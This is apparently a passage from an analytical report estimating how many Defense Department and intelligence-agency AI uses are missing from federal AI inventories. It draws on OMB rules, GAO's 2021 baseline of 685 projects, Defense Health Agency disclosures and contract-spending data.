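Six publications are too few to measure how common these errors are. In this group, the outdated base came from the reporting, since OMB had corrected its own page in January 2025. The confusion about scope came partly from OMB's vague wording and Martorana's post, and some headlines added to it. Most of the articles stated the exemption somewhere. Only the two short summaries, by ExecutiveGov and CDO Magazine, omitted it and so gave no sign that the Pentagon was missing.

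## How to estimate what the totals leave out

Nobody has published a total for the military and intelligence AI uses that the inventories leave out. Partial figures are available from the Defense Department, auditors and contract data, but they do not all measure the same thing. The department's own counts are the most direct evidence, since outsiders can see little of its AI.

### The figures OMB required in 2024

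For about a year, OMB's rules required agencies to publish something close to the missing number. Young's memo M-24-10 required them to "report and release aggregate metrics" every year on AI uses they did not have to list individually, with the Defense Department's uses as an example. Agencies had to report how many of these uses affected people's rights or safety, and whether those uses complied with the memo's safeguards. The memo did not apply to national security systems, so even complete metrics would have covered AI in the department's hospitals and personnel offices much better than AI in its weapons.

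OMB's instructions for the 2024 inventory repeated that agencies had to report the aggregate metrics to OMB and release them to the public, but the section on how to comply did little more than link to an online form. For waived safeguards, the instructions set a deadline of December 1, 2024, and named the web page where agencies had to post a summary. They set no date or place for publishing the aggregate metrics, so the department could have filled in the form without making any of the figures public.

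No such metrics from the department appear to be public. In 2024 it released the *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* from its Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO), who was also its chief AI officer under OMB's rules. The statement cites the department's exemption under the Act and describes "an internal AI use case inventory", which the CDAO's office was starting with an initial list of uses. It contains no total and no count of uses that affect rights or safety, and it does not mention the duty to publish metrics.

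The statement reports that the department had no waivers, but this is almost no evidence of how many uses it had, because a department could waive no safeguards whether it had five uses or five thousand. CDAO was also still identifying which uses the safeguards might cover.

The requirement lasted for only one inventory. Neither Vought's memo M-25-21 nor OMB's 2025 guidance has a similar rule. The department should still have some numbers internally, because M-25-21 requires chief AI officers to track high-impact uses centrally. The memo also requires large agencies to publish an AI strategy covering their most impactful current and planned uses, which can supply examples but not a total.

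National security systems had separate rules. The framework issued with the Biden administration's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI required agencies to make a yearly internal inventory of their high-impact AI uses in those systems. Agencies did not have to list other uses. Trump issued a newer memorandum, NSPM-11, in 2026. Whether or not it kept the inventory, no public total from these lists exists.

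### The Pentagon's 2021 baseline

The only public count of AI projects across the Defense Department is more than five years old. It exists because Congress, in a statement accompanying its spending law for 2021, told the department to catalog its AI projects separately, even though the department is exempt from the public inventory.

The Joint AI Center, CDAO's predecessor, found 685 projects as of April 2021. GAO published the breakdown in February 2022, in a report on AI for weapon systems:

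| Part of the department | Funded through research and development | Funded through procurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force and Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other, including combatant commands | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| All | 602 | 83 | 685 |

The center built this list from budget documents, which explains most of its weaknesses. It left out classified projects and anything funded through operations and maintenance accounts. The center said it did not analyze the budget justifications for either because they were not machine-readable. Officials expected to find more projects in the operations accounts but could not estimate how many.

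Operations accounts pay for the department's day-to-day running. A personnel office that subscribes to a commercial AI tool would probably pay for it from such an account, so the tool would be missing from the 685. The baseline is therefore probably least complete for the routine administrative uses that make up much of the civilian inventories.

The list is also weighted toward research, since research funds paid for 88% of the projects. GAO found that the budget documents did not describe what the AI was for or show how much of a project's cost went to it. The department could not tell how many of the 685 projects were for combat and how many were for logistics, or how much it was spending on AI overall.

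The baseline also comes from an earlier period of the technology. Officials in the Pentagon's research and engineering office told GAO that the department was only starting to explore deep neural networks and had none in use. Chatbots built on such networks have since spread throughout the government.

In March 2022, GAO published a wider review of the department's AI strategies and its inventory. The department agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations, including one to draw up a roadmap for a complete and accurate inventory. It promised the roadmap by the end of 2022, but the version that satisfied GAO came after Biden's October 2023 order, when OMB asked for a plan to capture the department's AI investments.

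GAO now lists six of the seven recommendations as implemented, including the roadmap and a shared vocabulary for AI work. The remaining one is to issue guidance on who is responsible for what when parts of the department work together on AI. CDAO issued a charter in November 2024, but when the department reorganized the office in August 2025, CDAO had not yet published the directive that was to define those roles.

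GAO closed the recommendation as "implemented" because the Pentagon had produced a plan with milestones and completion dates. In its notes on the recommendation, GAO does not say that the inventory is finished, and it gives no newer total than 685.

### What parts of the department have disclosed

Some defense organizations publish their own figures. The Defense Health Agency, which runs military hospitals and clinics, is the most useful example because its work has close civilian equivalents. In *Defense Health Agency reports widespread AI adoption*, Dille (2026) writes that the agency's first annual report details more than 400 AI projects, from clinical care to administration.

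That is close to the 447 uses that the Department of Health and Human Services, the largest civilian filer, listed for 2025, yet none of the Pentagon agency's projects has to appear in the federal total. The comparison is loose because the Pentagon agency counts "projects" and may include research that OMB's rules exclude, and the published summary of its figure does not separate projects in use from planned ones.

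The 2021 baseline may also be a poor guide to the present, because the health agency's projects alone equal almost 60% of the 685 that the Joint AI Center found across the whole department. Either military AI has grown a great deal since 2021 or the center's budget search missed many projects of this kind, and probably both are true.

An earlier military health count was much lower. According to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), the office of the assistant secretary of defense for health affairs identified over 120 active projects in January 2024. The projects included models for mental health, image processing for radiology and tools for reviewing clinical notes.

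The later count of AI uses in military medicine is more than three times the earlier one, made less than three years before. Part of the rise may come from a change in reporting, as NASA's did, because the two counts come from different offices and the earlier one covered only "active" projects. Some of the growth is surely real. Between October 31 and December 11, 2025, for instance, the Defense Health Agency tried out an AI tool that records and analyzes conversations. Veterans Affairs would have had to report the same trial in its hospitals to OMB.

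Disclosures like these can contain details that an inventory entry would not. In the fall of 2024, more than 200 participants, including clinicians, tested three popular language models as clinical note summarizers and medical advice chatbots. The tests produced over 800 findings of possible bias or vulnerability, according to the Military Health System. Readers interested in risk may learn more from that exercise than from any count of use cases.

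GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform, reportedly had 1.5 million users in June 2026. Nobody can convert that number of users into a number of uses. Under the civilian rules, the platform could account for no entries or dozens, depending on what its users do with it.

These disclosures are also a skewed sample, because organizations choose when to publish and are more likely to do so when the number makes them look modern. Less of the work in a hospital system needs to be kept secret than in a missile program. Multiplying the health agency's 400 projects by the number of defense agencies would give a sound estimate only if military medicine were typical of the department, and there is no evidence that it is.

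### The intelligence agencies

There appears to be no public total for the Intelligence Community, or for either the CIA or the National Security Agency. This is unsurprising, since even OMB's 2024 rules did not require intelligence agencies to provide the summary figures that the Defense Department had to report.

The Pentagon's baseline does not show how many AI projects the intelligence agencies have, even though several of those agencies belong to the Defense Department. The Joint AI Center left out classified projects, and the breakdown puts 125 projects from many unnamed organizations into an "other" category, so readers cannot tell whether any of them belonged to an intelligence agency. An estimate that covers the Pentagon should therefore not be described as covering the intelligence agencies as well.

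### Contract records

Contracts are less direct evidence because they show what the government buys, not how it uses AI, but they cover defense and civilian agencies in the same way. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) searched descriptions of federal contracts for the keyword "AI" and found 1,743 contracts, of which the Defense Department had 1,319, or 76%.

*Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) puts the department's share of potential contract value even higher, at $90.7 billion, or 98.9%. Potential value is the most the government could pay under a contract. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion, about 8% of the potential total for all agencies, and the 98.9% figure does not measure the department's share of that sum.

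A keyword search can miss contracts described as "machine learning" or known only by a program name, and it can include contracts in which AI is a minor part. Classified contracts are unlikely to be in the data. But the gap in potential value between defense and civilian contracts is so large that ordinary errors would not reverse it. For the defense share to be below 90%, the search must have missed about $9 billion in civilian contracts, roughly eight times the civilian value it found.

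The growth figures deserve less trust. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) gives $355 million as the amount committed in 2024, while the same researchers' other article gives $675 million. Both articles report growth of 966%, which fits only the higher figure. The reported 1,605% rise in the Defense Department's potential contract value is also a problem, because it implies about $5.3 billion in 2024, more than the $4.6 billion the researchers give for all agencies that year.

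Contract counts are also an unreliable basis for estimating the Defense Department's AI uses, because nothing suggests that its ratio of uses to contracts is the same as that of civilian agencies. The department has about three times as many AI contracts as all civilian agencies together, so scaling up the 3,611 civilian uses would give it more than 11,000. But civilian agencies reported those uses with only 424 AI contracts, which suggests that many uses do not come from a contract with "AI" in its description. Agencies build some tools themselves and get others inside ordinary software.

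Estimating the number of Pentagon AI uses from contract values gives absurd results. Denford and colleagues report AI contracts worth $138 million at Health and Human Services and $45 million at NASA. If the Pentagon had as many uses per contract dollar as Health and Human Services, it would have about 294,000, and at NASA's ratio it would have about 857,000. The contract data support the claim that defense accounts for most of what the government may spend on AI, but they can't be used to estimate the number of uses.

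### A worked example

The Pentagon's 2021 baseline of 685 projects is the only figure that allows even a rough comparison across the whole department. GAO's audit of the civilian inventories for fiscal 2022 found roughly 1,200 uses. Adding the Pentagon's projects would raise that total by about 57%.

This is a fair illustration of how much an exemption can matter, but it is not an estimate for today, because the baseline dates from April 2021 and both military and civilian AI have changed since. Applying the 57% to the 2025 total would suggest about 2,060 defense uses, but that assumes the Pentagon's count would have grown at the same rate as the civilian count, including the civilian growth that came from changes in reporting.

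The true increase could also be below 57%, even though the Joint AI Center left out so much. One budget project might support several use cases, or several projects might feed into one. OMB's rules also exclude much research, and research accounts funded 602 of the 685 projects. Counting only the 83 projects funded through procurement would make the increase about 7%. That would be too strict, because the rules do cover some research, but it shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as a use case.

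A more recent calculation uses the Defense Health Agency's figure of about 400 projects, which equals about 11% of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory. If only half of those projects met OMB's definition of a use case, this one agency would still add more than 5% to the total. The dates do not quite match because the agency's report came out in December 2026, but the gap is months rather than years.

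All of these sums count every use equally. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the AI-enabled targeting system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). If the Pentagon had to list its uses, Maven might count as one entry, the same as the Marshals Service's tool for finding duplicate prisoner records.
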